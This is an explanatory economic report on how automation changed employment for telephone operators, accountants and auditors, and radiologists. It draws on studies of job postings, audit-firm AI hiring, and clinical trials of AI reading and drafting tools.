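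Feigenbaum and Gross find no effect of the cutovers on whether young women had jobs. The cutovers eliminated operator jobs held by 0.66 per cent of all young women in the group, working or not, while the share who were working rose by 0.03 percentage points. But the margin of error is about 0.8 points in either direction, so the data don't quite exclude a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs. The evidence on wages is weaker, because the census did not record them before 1940 and the estimates are compatible with a change of 10 per cent in either direction.

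Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not previously employed secretaries. Savings from the new technology can't explain these jobs, since dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret the growth as new work of the kind Acemoglu and Restrepo describe, and suggest that doctors and lawyers may have wanted stenographers but struggled to compete with the telephone company for them. The evidence is indirect, because the census does not record why employers hired anyone. Office work was also growing across the country, which gave young women other jobs to take. Employment among young women fell after cutovers in the cities where the Great Depression was most severe, and manufacturing cities, where men held most of the jobs, also adjusted less well.

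### Women who were already operators

Historians usually struggle to follow women from one census to the next because many changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross linked women's records using family trees that amateur genealogists had put online. They traced 27,473 operators from 1920 to 1930 or from 1930 to 1940, and compared most of them with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhood.

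Operators whose city cut over to mechanical switching were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators ten years later, a reduction of about a third. Many would have left the job anyway, which limited the effect. Turnover ran as high as 40 per cent a year, and many women left paid work when they married. The effect was largest for operators aged 26 or over, who were more likely to have made a career of the job. They were 12 to 14 points less likely to still be operators and about 7 points less likely to have any paid work. The effect on employment was smaller and less certain for younger operators.

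Operators who kept working were about 10 percentage points more likely to be in a lower-paying occupation than before, and the typical pay in their new occupations was about 5 per cent lower than it would have been without a cutover. This measure uses median earnings for each occupation, so it misses pay cuts within an occupation. Few found another job with the telephone company, and a cutover raised the chance of doing so by only about 1 percentage point.

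A census every ten years also misses what happened in between. Feigenbaum and Gross cite a 1933 government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs in other industries, which leaves 27 in neither group. Many had been unemployed for a time and then earned less. The Depression probably made these outcomes worse.

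The employment rate of a city's young women would therefore have been a poor measure of how its operators fared. A large share of local operator jobs disappeared at once, and experienced operators suffered lasting losses, but the next cohort of young women found other jobs at roughly the usual rate.

### Why more calls did not save the work

Americans made 31.6 billion telephone calls in 1927 and 33.6 billion in 1937, but the number of women working in the industry fell from about 243,000 to 203,000. Once a city had dial service, additional local calls created almost no work for operators, because an ordinary call no longer needed one. In the employment formula, this is the case where the machine removes all the labour, so employment is zero however strongly demand responds to price. Feigenbaum and Gross find that telephone rates usually rose after a city switched to dial, because AT&T cited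 the cost of the equipment when it asked regulators for an increase.

Demand supported operators' jobs while some calls still needed them. According to Econ Focus, the country had around 178,000 operators in 1920 and nearly twice as many by mid-century, even though most Bell telephones had dials by 1940. Operators still handled long-distance calls and collect calls (paid for by the recipient), according to *Telephone Operators* in ETHW, an online encyclopaedia of engineering history. Hotels, hospitals and other organisations outside the telephone industry employed another 41,000 operators in 1940, up from fewer than 6,000 in 1920. Copper shortages also stopped AT&T from installing new dial equipment during the Second World War, which probably preserved some local switching jobs.

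By 1960 the number of operators had fallen below 250,000. In 1964 the economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker suggested that the decline might be nearly over, since no machine in the foreseeable future would handle the remaining variety of calls, which included credit card calls, directory enquiries, conference calls and long-distance calls from telephone booths. The following year, the Bell System installed its first permanent fully electronic switching system, in Succasunna, New Jersey. Only 40,000 operators were left by 1984, so the tasks that dialling did not automate kept large numbers of people employed for about half a century after AT&T began automating local calls.

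## Accountants and auditors, from spreadsheets to AI

The law requires a listed company to have an auditor, whereas telephone companies could do without operators once callers dialled for themselves. In an audit, independent accountants examine a company's financial statements and give an opinion on whether they present its finances fairly. The opinion offers reasonable assurance, but not a guarantee, that the statements contain no material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to affect an investor's decision.

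A company pays for its own audit, although the auditor's opinion mainly serves shareholders and lenders. They need the check because managers know more about the business and may gain from flattering figures, but a small shareholder has little reason to pay for a check that benefits all the others. Since the 1930s, US securities law has required listed companies to have their accounts audited, and British law requires an audit of most larger companies, listed or not. These laws turn part of the need for review into paid work for auditors.

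They also make the number of audits insensitive to price, since a company offered an audit at half price would still buy only one a year. When elasticity is near zero, the employment formula implies that cutting the labour in each audit by 30 per cent cuts auditors' work by about 30 per cent. Employment can stay level only if audit firms spend the saved hours on more thorough checks, or if somebody requires more checking.

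### The steps of an audit

Auditors first work out where the financial statements are most likely to be wrong. They test the company's internal controls, such as a rule that the employee who approves an invoice may not also pay it. They compare a sample of transactions with contracts, invoices and bank records, count some of the stock, and question managers about estimates such as how many customers will fail to pay. A partner at the audit firm reviews the work and signs the opinion.

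Software can do much of the comparing in an audit. For *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?* (2022), Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues interviewed 17 partners at the eight largest US accounting firms. These firms used AI to flag odd entries, match orders with invoices and customers' debts with cash received, and read leases and contracts. The partners saw the greatest effect in industries with many small, repetitive transactions, such as retail. Software can also speed up stocktaking. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?* (Law and Shen, 2024) cites a study in which drones and counting software cut a count from 681 hours to 19.

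Software can also replace sampling. If an auditor checks n entries at random and a share p of all entries are wrong, the chance of finding at least one error is about 1 − (1 − p)^n. An auditor who checks 60 entries when 1 per cent are wrong has a 45 per cent chance. A program can examine every entry, though it may miss a fraud whose paperwork looks normal. It can also add to the review work. If it flags 0.1 per cent of a million entries, people have 1,000 to investigate instead of 60, unless the firm sets it to flag fewer.

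Forecasts for accountants and auditors varied widely. Frey and Osborne gave the occupation a 94 per cent probability of automation. Law and Shen contrast this with a 2018 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which ranked auditors in the bottom fifth of 964 occupations by suitability for machine learning.

### Bookkeepers and accountants after the spreadsheet

Accounting went through one large software change before AI. On paper, changing one figure in a budget meant recalculating every total that depended on it. VisiCalc, the first widely sold spreadsheet program, automated this in 1979, and Lotus 1-2-3 and Microsoft Excel followed in the 1980s.

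| Employed people | 1983 | 2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.97 million | 1.72 million | −13% |
| Accountants and auditors | 1.11 million | 1.59 million | +44% |
| All occupations | 100.8 million | 135.2 million | +34% |

By 2016 there were roughly 1.1 million clerks and 1.8 million accountants and auditors, though these figures are only loosely comparable with those from before 2003, when the classification of occupations changed.

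Between 1983 and 2000, accountants and auditors gained almost twice as many jobs as clerks lost. But employment in the two occupations together grew by only 8 per cent while total employment grew by 34 per cent, so their share of the workforce shrank. The number of accountants and auditors grew only a little faster than total employment, and a larger economy would have needed more of them even without spreadsheets. The episode therefore does not prove that software creates more accounting jobs than it destroys, though people often cite it as proof.

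The spreadsheet displaced clerks by taking over their arithmetic, but it probably complemented accountants. It let accountants test ten versions of a budget in the time one used to take, which made their judgement more useful. Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter note that technology can also let accountants move from verifying accounts to advisory work.

Few bookkeeping clerks could easily move into the growing occupation, because accountants usually need a degree. In May 2024 the median accountant or auditor earned about $81,700, and the median bookkeeping clerk earned about $49,200. *Will AI Replace Accountants?*, an article by the software vendor Kognitos, cites Bureau of Labor Statistics projections that employment in the two occupations will keep diverging, with accountants and auditors growing by about 5 per cent by 2034 and clerks declining by about 6 per cent.

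### Demand created by law

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 increased demand for auditing for reasons unrelated to technology. Congress passed it after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom. The Act required managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and auditors of the larger companies to give an opinion on those controls as well as on the accounts. It also created a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to inspect audit firms.

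The Act cannot explain the growth in the number of accountants and auditors between 1983 and 2000, because it had not yet passed. It may explain much of the growth in the following years, when computing also kept getting cheaper. Software therefore does not account for the whole increase since the 1980s, since Congress created some of those jobs.

Congress has also removed some of this demand. In 2010 it permanently exempted the smallest listed companies from the requirement for an auditor's opinion on their controls, and in 2012 it exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years. Comparing companies just above and below the cutoffs for these exemptions would measure the effect of legal requirements on audit work much better than national employment figures do, because both groups can buy the same software. Laws requiring audits of AI developers could create work in the same way,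 and later amendments could remove it.

### Slower growth at firms that invested in AI

Fedyk and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that AI displaces auditors. They identified AI workers by searching the job titles and descriptions in more than 310,000 résumés from the 36 largest US audit firms, covering 2010 to 2019, for terms such as "machine learning". AI workers made up 0.08 per cent of staff in 2010 and 0.37 per cent in 2019. Fedyk and colleagues then compared firms by how much this share had risen over three years.

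Audit quality improved more at firms that had hired more AI workers. A restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, suggests that the auditor missed an error. Fedyk and colleagues report that a one-standard-deviation larger rise in a firm's share of AI workers went with a 5.0 per cent reduction in the likelihood of a restatement. Because their outcome is a yes-or-no variable, the figure means five percentage points. About 14 per cent of the accounts were restated, so this is a fall of more than a third. Investment in AI by the audited companies made almost no difference.

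The same increase in AI workers was associated with 3.6 per cent fewer accounting employees (audit and tax combined) after three years and 7.1 per cent fewer after four. There was no clear effect after one or two years. Junior staff accounted for most of the change, with 5.7 per cent fewer after three years and 11.8 per cent fewer after four. The estimates for managers and partners are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

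These figures compare growth rates, so they do not show that firms shrank. If similar firms grew by 20 per cent over three years, the estimate implies that a firm with more AI workers grew by 16.4 per cent. Fedyk and colleagues report that accountants' share of staff in the sample fell by 11 per cent, but total staff more than doubled between 2010 and 2019, so the number of accountants almost certainly rose.

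The evidence on jobs is also much weaker than the number of résumés suggests. The three-year result is based on 131 observations, each for one firm in one year, and the four-year result on 117. Many of these cover overlapping periods at the same firms. The three-year estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weak standard. Law and Shen tried to replicate the analysis and found that the result depended on including two closely related controls, for firm size and for membership of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC).

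The size of the effect raises a further doubt. Across the audits in the sample, one standard deviation in the share of AI workers was about 0.07 percentage points, or seven workers in a firm of 10,000. If all 10,000 were accountants, a fall of 3.6 per cent would be 360 jobs, about 50 for each extra AI worker. An effect that large isn't impossible, because a small team can build a tool that thousands of auditors use. But firms that hire AI workers probably differ in other ways, for example by moving routine work to countries with lower wages. Fedyk and colleagues did control for other technical skills when they studied restatements, and the effect of AI remained.

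### More auditors at offices that hired AI workers

Law and Shen reached the opposite conclusion with similar data. They used more than 407,000 résumés from 648 offices of 163 US audit firms and recorded when each office hired its first AI employee. They then compared how the number of auditors changed at offices that had hired an AI employee and at offices that had not hired one, controlling for permanent differences between offices and for national trends.

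Offices that hired an AI employee had 4.3 per cent more auditors than they would otherwise have had, or about three more in an average office of 77. The number of junior auditors rose by 4.7 per cent and of mid-level auditors by 3.3 per cent, with no clear change among senior ones. The offices also asked more often for problem-solving and other cognitive skills in their advertisements for auditors. Law and Shen found more accurate warnings about companies at risk of failure, and fewer serious restatements, at these offices.

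An office that expects more business may hire both auditors and AI specialists, so growth could have caused the AI hiring rather than the other way round. To address this, Law and Shen predicted AI hiring from the share of each state's workforce with a degree in information technology, which they argue should not directly affect demand for auditors. The resulting estimate, 0.78 on a logarithmic scale, implies that hiring an AI employee would more than double the number of auditors, which is far too large an effect to believe. States with many technology graduates probably also have fast-growing companies that need auditors for other reasons, so the test does little to show whether AI hiring caused the growth.

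Interviews with partners leave the disagreement unresolved. None of the 11 partners who spoke to Law and Shen thought AI had replaced or would replace auditors, and several said it had brought in business and so increased their staff. The partners interviewed by Fedyk and colleagues agreed that AI removed lower-level tasks. One said an auditor now handled up to ten clients, compared with three a decade earlier. If the number of clients were fixed, that change would eliminate 70 per cent of auditors, but neither study found a decline close to that size.

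### Fewer vacancies at other companies

A third study covers accountants at ordinary companies, including companies whose accounts the auditors check. *AI and the accounting profession*, a summary published in May 2026 by the University of North Carolina's Kenan-Flagler Business School, describes research by Daniela De la Parra, John Gallemore, Stephen Glaeser and Jens Böke. They analysed more than 76 million job postings from about 6,800 public companies between 2014 and 2023.

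Each posting for a specialist who combined AI and accounting skills was associated with about five fewer postings that required accounting skills, including about two fewer for traditional roles such as auditor or tax specialist. Companies that invested in AI filed their annual reports about five days sooner, and a typical company's audit costs fell by roughly $425,000. The number of restatements did not change, which agrees with Fedyk and colleagues' finding that the audited company's own AI has little effect on them.

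Job postings measure recruitment, which can fall while employment stays the same. If fewer accountants resign, a company needs fewer replacements. A company may also stop advertising for accountants because it has moved the work to an outside firm, and the jobs have moved with it. But a company that wants fewer accountants will usually stop recruiting before it dismisses anyone, so a fall in postings can be an early sign of a decline in employment.

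### Whether the findings can be reconciled

| | Fedyk and colleagues | Law and Shen | UNC Kenan-Flagler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers | 36 audit firms | 648 offices of 163 audit firms | about 6,800 public companies |
| Period | 2010–2019 | 2011–2019 | 2014–2023 |
| Sign of AI investment | rise in AI workers' share of staff | first AI employee at the office | postings combining AI and accounting |
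| Measure of jobs | growth in audit and tax staff | number of auditors | job postings |
| Result | 3.6% lower after three years, 7.1% after four | 4.3% higher | about five fewer postings per specialist |

The two studies of audit firms can both be right. Suppose a firm has 1,000 auditors, 200 of them in offices that hire AI staff. AI tools then reduce the firm's total by 3.6 per cent, with auditor numbers falling by about 0.2 per cent in the offices with AI staff and 4.5 per cent in the others. A comparison between offices would show a gain from AI of 4.3 percentage points, even though the firm had lost 36 auditors, because it cannot detect a loss that all the offices share.

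How likely this is depends on where firms make decisions about AI. Fedyk and colleagues describe a centralised system in which a few hubs build tools for the whole firm. When they measured AI hiring by office, its relationship with restatements almost disappeared. The partners in Law and Shen's study agreed that firms develop the tools centrally but said local offices often decide whether to use them. If most tools reach every office, differences in AI hiring between offices are a poor guide to differences in how their auditors work.

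Timing could also explain part of the difference. Fedyk and colleagues found no reduction until the third year. Law and Shen averaged over all the years after an office's first AI hire, and some offices made that hire shortly before the data ended. An office might add auditors while it introduces a new system and hire fewer later.

An office or firm can also grow by taking clients from rivals, which adds nothing to employment in the industry. Law and Shen controlled for each office's number of clients and audit fees, so such gains should explain little of their result. But their client data cover only audits of public companies and would miss new work for private ones.

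All three studies treat AI hiring as a sign of AI use. Smaller audit firms often buy their software, so they may use a lot of AI without employing anyone who builds it. Hiring has become a worse measure since the studies' data ended, because a firm can now give every auditor an AI agent by buying a subscription. Up to 2019, AI probably had a small effect on the number of auditors, and the evidence does not show whether it raised or lowered that number. The evidence of lower demand is somewhat stronger for accountants inside companies, where the law does not require an independent person to do the work.

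### Fees and regulation since the arrival of generative AI

More recent systems can do more of the work. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, describes research by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie on generative AI in everyday accounting. Using data from 79 small and mid-sized firms, they found that accountants who adopted generative AI supported 55 per cent more clients a week. At that rate, the same number of clients would need about 35 per cent fewer accountants. The estimate may be too high for the profession as a whole, since the most capable accountants may have been the first to adopt AI.

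AI's effect on auditing jobs depends partly on who keeps the savings. Fedyk and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation rise in AI investment was followed by fees that were 0.9 per cent lower after one year and 2.1 per cent lower after three, or about $55,000 on the average fee of $2.63 million. Law and Shen found no reduction in fees, which the audit partners in their study attributed to the cost of the technology, higher pay and the continuing need to meet audit standards. The much larger saving in the North Carolina study came from AI at the audited company, whose records may have become easier to check.

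In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that KPMG's international organisation had pressed its own auditor, Grant Thornton, to pass on savings from AI, and that the fee had fallen by about 14 per cent. Lower fees leave an audit firm less money for extra checking. EY, by contrast, has presented AI as a way to do more, and Cohn (2026) reports in *EY leverages AI for audit* that the firm is using it to make audits more thorough and is turning auditors into AI developers.

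Regulators allow audit firms to use AI but hold them responsible for the result. In the United States, the PCAOB adopted rules in 2024 for auditors who analyse data with software, covering the reliability of the data and the investigation of items the software flags. The rules, which apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, set no minimum number of hours or staff. In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council reported in June 2025 that the six largest audit firms did not formally measure how their automated tools affected audit quality. Without such measurements, a regulator would struggle to tell whether a firm that reduced its audit work had dropped necessary checks.

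### Junior hiring

Fedyk and colleagues found the largest losses among junior staff, and recent announcements have mostly concerned the same group. Mousicos (2025), in *PwC Aims To Cut 200 Entry-Level Jobs Amid AI Development*, reported that the British firm planned to recruit fewer graduates. A year later it had taken on about 1,300 entry-level recruits, roughly as many as the year before, according to Harris-Davison (2026), in *PwC chief*. Its chief executive, Marco Amitrano, denied that AI was the reason for weaker recruitment. He blamed economic instability and low investment, and expected hiring to recover. Stan (2026), in *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job*, reports that the US firm is hiring fewer junior accountants and consultants and more data scientists, a shift its chief executive has described.

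Firms may also be taking on fewer graduates because fewer staff are leaving. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *How AI is forcing the Big Four to rethink graduate training*, notes that graduates are staying longer after they finish their training. In Law and Shen's American data, average staff turnover was 23 per cent a year. If it fell to 20 per cent, a firm could keep the same number of staff with 13 per cent fewer recruits. PwC cut its intake by 200, from what appears to have been about 1,500, which is also 13 per cent. The two figures match by coincidence, but the calculation shows that a cut of this size need not mean fewer jobs.

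Job cuts elsewhere are equally hard to attribute to AI. KPMG UK announced 200 redundancies in September 2026, six months after putting nearly 600 jobs at risk. The Irish Times' *KPMG UK to cut another 200 jobs, including roles working on AI* (2026) reports that staff heard the firm needed to "right-size" the affected businesses. Large accounting firms also sell tax advice and consulting, so their total hiring and redundancies are a poor measure of demand for auditors.

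Gallemore expects a much larger change than the North Carolina study has measured so far, and thinks a company that once needed 10 or 20 junior accountants might need only two to oversee the process. Audit firms would then have to find another way to train these overseers, because today's partners learned to recognise a suspicious entry by checking thousands of ordinary ones as juniors. Ward-Brennan reports that all the Big Four have recently overhauled their graduate training or are doing so now, as AI takes over many tasks that graduates used to do.

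## Radiologists after the 2016 forecast that AI would replace them

In 2016, a leading computer scientist said that people should stop training radiologists. A radiologist is a doctor who interprets medical images, such as X-rays and computed tomography (CT) scans, and reports the findings to the doctor who ordered them. The job looked easy to automate because the images are digital and reading them mostly involves recognising patterns. Ten years later, the United States has more radiologists, and hospitals struggle to recruit enough of them.

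### Hinton's forecast and his later correction

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, made the forecast at a machine learning conference in Toronto. He said that within five years deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, would "do better than radiologists". According to a paraphrase in the forum post *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, he allowed that it might take ten. Mukherjee (2017), in *AI versus MD*, quotes him making the same allowance in an interview.

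Hinton advised that "people should stop training radiologists now". Gans, who was there, treats this advice separately from the forecast because only the forecast lay within Hinton's expertise. Even if the forecast was right, the advice made sense only if reading images was most of the job, hospitals could let software do it, and demand for scans would not grow enough to make up for the lost work.

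Hinton has since withdrawn part of the remark. He told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction (*Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie). In a 2026 interview with Big Technology, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he said he was mistaken because cheaper reading leads doctors to order more scans, and because he had based his idea of the job on a former student who did nothing but read scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but said he did not know whether there would be fewer radiologists.

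For single findings on test images, AI became more accurate than radiologists well within the five years Hinton forecast. The researcher Deena Mousa notes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists in 2017. Companies have since released models that outperform radiologists on standardised tests for hundreds of diseases. But radiologists look for everything that might be wrong on a scan, and until recently few systems attempted that.

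### Employment, pay and the number of scans

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent in ten years, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer, interviewed in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Training places reached a record 1,208 in 2025, 4 per cent more than the year before.

Some students seem to have taken Hinton's advice. Wachter writes in *Premature Autopsy* that graduates of American medical schools filled only 41 per cent of radiology training places in 2020 because students thought the career too risky. The number choosing diagnostic radiology had nearly doubled by 2024. Training often takes five or six years, so the dip would have reduced the number of new radiologists in about 2025 and worsened the present shortage, unless foreign graduates took the remaining places.

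RadBoard.io, a recruitment platform, counted 7,469 open job postings in May 2026, of which 1,470 were more than 60 days old. Some of these vacancies reflect departures rather than growth. Imaging Technology News (2025) reports that the share of radiologists leaving practice each year rose from 1.1 per cent in 2014 to 2.5 per cent in 2022.

Mousa puts radiologists' average pay in 2025 at $520,000, while Quiroz-Gutierrez puts it at $571,000, citing a study by the medical website Medscape that found a rise of 9 per cent in a year. That rise implies average pay of about $524,000 the year before, so the lower figure is probably for 2024. Even the lower figure is over 48 per cent higher than average pay in 2015, before adjusting for inflation.

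The number of scans grew faster than the number of radiologists. Radiology Business' *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden* describes a study, published in the Journal of the American College of Radiology, of more than 46 million examinations at about 170 American practice sites. Examinations rose by roughly 31 per cent between 2018 and early 2025, or almost 5 per cent a year, though Quiroz-Gutierrez reports a 25 per cent rise from what appears to be the same study. The number of radiologists at these sites rose by nearly 24 per cent. That is well above Herpfer's national figure, so the sites may have taken work from other practices, and the 31 per cent figure may overstate national growth in examinations.

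The average radiologist in the study read 49.1 examinations a day at the start and 49.4 at the end. These averages do not fit the totals exactly, because 24 per cent more radiologists, each working about 5 per cent fewer days at the same pace, would have read less than 20 per cent more examinations. But both sets of figures indicate that practices handled the extra scans mostly by employing more people, and that radiologists did not work much faster than in 2018.

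### Why hospitals still needed radiologists

A model can lose accuracy at a hospital whose patients and scanners differ from those its developers used. Mousa reports drops of up to 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals. Of the 2024 models whose makers disclosed the number of test sites, 38 per cent were tested on data from only one hospital. Developers also tend to train models on clear images with undisputed diagnoses, which doctors find easiest. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding. Benchmarks therefore overstate how well software works in practice, though a hospital can address some of these problems by testing or retraining a model on its own scans.

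A more basic limit is that most tools look for one condition in one type of image. Wachter describes a demonstration in which a system found a fracture in one forearm bone but missed another an inch away in the other bone, because its developers had not trained it on that bone. About 60 per cent of the models are for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer, but these cover only a minority of scans. A patient with unexplained weight loss could have any of hundreds of conditions, so a radiologist with a tool for one of them still has to examine the whole scan.

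Such a tool can even add work, because somebody has to check its alerts. Curtis Langlotz, who directs a centre for AI in medical imaging at Stanford, makes this point in an interview in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Hardner, 2026). Many radiologists have not adopted the tools at all. The City University of New York's journalism school reports that around 30 per cent of US radiologists used AI in their routine work in 2025.

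Radiologists also do more than read images. Mousa cites a 2012 study in which staff radiologists at three hospitals spent only 36 per cent of their time reading images. They spent the rest on activities such as overseeing examinations, advising other doctors and teaching. If software did all the reading and the number of scans stayed the same, these hospitals would still need 64 per cent of the radiologists' hours.

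Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. In the identity for hours of review, this rule fixes the share of studies sent to people at 100 per cent for these patients, however accurate the software becomes. The rule does not set the time per item, so a radiologist could comply by spending one minute checking a draft instead of ten minutes writing a report.

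Malpractice insurers give hospitals a further reason to keep a doctor involved. Insurers worry that one faulty program could harm many patients at once. According to Mousa, standard contracts now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and the insurer Berkley has a clause called the "Absolute AI Exclusion". Under such contracts, a hospital that let software sign reports would have to pay for any lawsuits itself, unless the software's maker agreed to.

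Rules and insurance explain why hospitals still employ radiologists, but not why those radiologists read about as many scans a day as before. The narrow scope of the tools is a better explanation.

### Digital images as a test of elastic demand

Hinton and Mousa both argue that demand for scans is elastic, so faster reading leads to more scans rather than fewer radiologists. Mousa's main evidence comes from the early 2000s, when digital images replaced film. At Vancouver General Hospital in Canada, radiologists' productivity rose by 27 per cent for ordinary X-rays and 98 per cent for CT within a year of the change. Mousa writes that no radiologists lost their jobs as a result. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of imaging examinations per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60 per cent, and an increase in visits to doctors does not account for the rise.

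The number of examinations has to grow as much as productivity to keep radiologists equally busy. If productivity had risen as much across the United States as it did in Vancouver, a 60 per cent rise in examinations would have been more than enough for ordinary X-rays but well short of the 98 per cent needed for CT. However, the 60 per cent figure covers all imaging, and CT may have grown faster than average. Doctors once ordered whole-body CT only for exceptional trauma cases, but it became a common choice as results arrived sooner.

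Waiting time was the barrier to imaging that fell most clearly. The median wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38 for patients discharged from emergency departments, and from 84 hours to 35 for patients admitted to hospital. If shorter waits caused the entire 60 per cent rise, the elasticity of demand with respect to waiting time was between about 0.5 and 0.7. Economists usually call demand "elastic" only when this value is above 1. The true value was probably lower than 0.5 to 0.7, because scanners also became faster and doctors found new uses for them.

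AI is more likely to increase the number of scans by shortening waits or making the results more useful than by making scans cheaper. Hinton calls the radiologist's work a significant part of the cost of a scan, but the scanner, the building and the technologists also cost money. If the radiologist accounts for a fifth of the total, halving that labour lowers the cost by only 10 per cent. By the employment formula, the price elasticity of demand would then have to be about 6.6 to keep the number of jobs level.

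The move to digital images supports a limited version of the argument. Radiologists became much more productive, the number of scans rose steeply, and the profession did not shrink. But a radiologist still read every image, so the move is better evidence about the effects of software that helps radiologists than of software that replaces them.

### Other reasons for the growth in scans

Since 2014, however, waits have grown. AuntMinnie's *Imaging turnaround times continued to climb in 2024* reports that the time to return results for Medicare patients rose by 113 per cent between 2014 and 2023, and rose again the following year. If AI had increased demand by speeding up reports, as digital images apparently did, waits should have fallen. When scans and waits both increase, it is more likely that demand has grown for other reasons and radiologists cannot keep up. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes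 part of the rise in demand to AI tools making imaging cheaper and faster, but the longer waits suggest that this effect was small.

Population changes, including ageing, appear too slow to explain most of the increase in imaging. Older people use imaging at least twice as much as the rest of the population, and the large generation born after the Second World War has been passing 65. However, *Projected US Imaging Utilization, 2025 to 2055* (2025) estimates that the country will need only 17 to 27 per cent more imaging in 2055 than in 2023 if use per person stays at current levels. That is growth of less than 1 per cent a year, compared with almost 5 per cent in the study of 46 million examinations.

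Changes in medical practice probably matter more. *Study Shows 45 Percent Increase in Emergency Department Neuroimaging* (Hall, 2026) describes a study of nearly four million emergency department visits between 2016 and 2025. Over that period, the number of CT scans ordered per 1,000 visits rose by 33 per cent for the head without contrast dye, 53 per cent for the spine, and 77 per cent for the head and neck. Eric Christensen, who studies imaging at the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, told CUNY that a scan can save a busy emergency doctor from doing a full physical examination. Doctors also order scans to protect themselves against lawsuits. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 added to demand by giving more people health insurance.

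Radiologists' jobs therefore grew mostly alongside AI rather than because of it. If the number of scans had stayed at its 2016 level, even a small saving in time could have reduced the demand for radiologists.

### Time saved by tools that look for one finding

A randomised trial at Seoul National University Hospital, published in March 2026 and reported by AuntMinnie, tested whether AI makes radiologists faster. The researchers divided 911 adults who had come for a health check into two groups. For one group, radiologists used software that finds lung nodules, which are small spots that are occasionally cancer. They averaged 187 seconds per scan with the software and 172 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

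With the software, the radiologists found nodules in 53 per cent of people, compared with 33 per cent without it. They recommended follow-up scans for 15.3 per cent of people with the software and 7.4 per cent without it. The software therefore led to about eight more recommendations per 100 people examined, and radiologists would also have to read those scans. Doctors diagnosed no lung cancer in either group over the next seven months or so, but that is too short a period to show whether the extra findings mattered.

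A larger study, of 39,323 examinations at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, found a moderate saving. Hall (2026), in *Chest CT AI Software Facilitates Nearly 15 Percent Reduction in Reporting Time*, reports that the median reporting time for a chest CT fell from 21.3 minutes to 18.2 after the hospital introduced similar software. Chest specialists became 25 per cent faster and general radiologists only 2.6 per cent faster. The study compares periods before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed. The times come from computer logs, which can include interruptions.

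Results can also differ between hospitals in the same city. *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography* (2026) examines 185,044 reports from two hospitals in Beijing, with data up to 2022. It compares chest CT, where radiologists had AI for lung nodules, with other CT scans, where they did not. At one hospital, the software saved an average of 1.4 minutes per report, and the saving reached 2.7 minutes by the second year. At the other, reports took 0.9 minutes longer, a difference that could be due to chance. The second hospital adopted the software later and had no second-year data, so its radiologists may have had less time to get used to it.

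In these studies, AI's effect ranged from no clear time saving to cutting reporting time by about a quarter. Because adoption was also limited, AI had removed very little of radiologists' work by 2025. Gans argues that the survival of such an exposed profession should make us more confident that AI will not displace people elsewhere, but this inference is weak if the software had barely begun to do radiologists' work.

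### Systems that draft whole reports

Newer systems examine the whole image and write a draft report, which a radiologist corrects and signs. Some also use other information that a radiologist would consult. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the company Harrison.ai, describes a model that combines the image with earlier scans and the patient's history, both of which Wachter says AI would need to be useful. Because a doctor still signs the report, the payment rules and insurance exclusions don't prevent hospitals from using these drafts, which could save a lot of reading time.

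Researchers at Northwestern University built an AI system that drafts X-ray reports and tested it in everyday practice. According to AuntMinnie's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting*, radiologists using the drafts could do 79 shifts' work in about 67, a saving of 15 per cent. A later study of 52,230 CT scans, described in AuntMinnie's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time*, also found that drafts saved time. The X-ray study was not randomised, and in both studies the researchers were evaluating their own system.

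The largest time saving comes from a small test outside routine practice. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists reported taking an average of 26 minutes to interpret a CT scan and prepare the report without the developers' system, and 13 minutes with it. These self-reported times are weak evidence of what would happen in a busy department, and the developers say that accuracy and safety need separate study.

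AI drafts could also make radiology reports more accurate. *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) covers preliminary results that the company Aidoc released on 30 November 2026. Specialists reviewed more than 20,000 reports without knowing which radiologists had used Aidoc's drafting system. They found discrepancies in 2.4 per cent of CT reports written with it and 4.4 per cent of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the figures were 3.3 and 4.8 per cent. The system is still investigational. In June 2026 the Food and Drug Administration, the US medical device regulator, gave its chest X-ray version a "breakthrough" designation (*FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). The designation can speed up the agency's review but does not allow Aidoc to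 sell the product.

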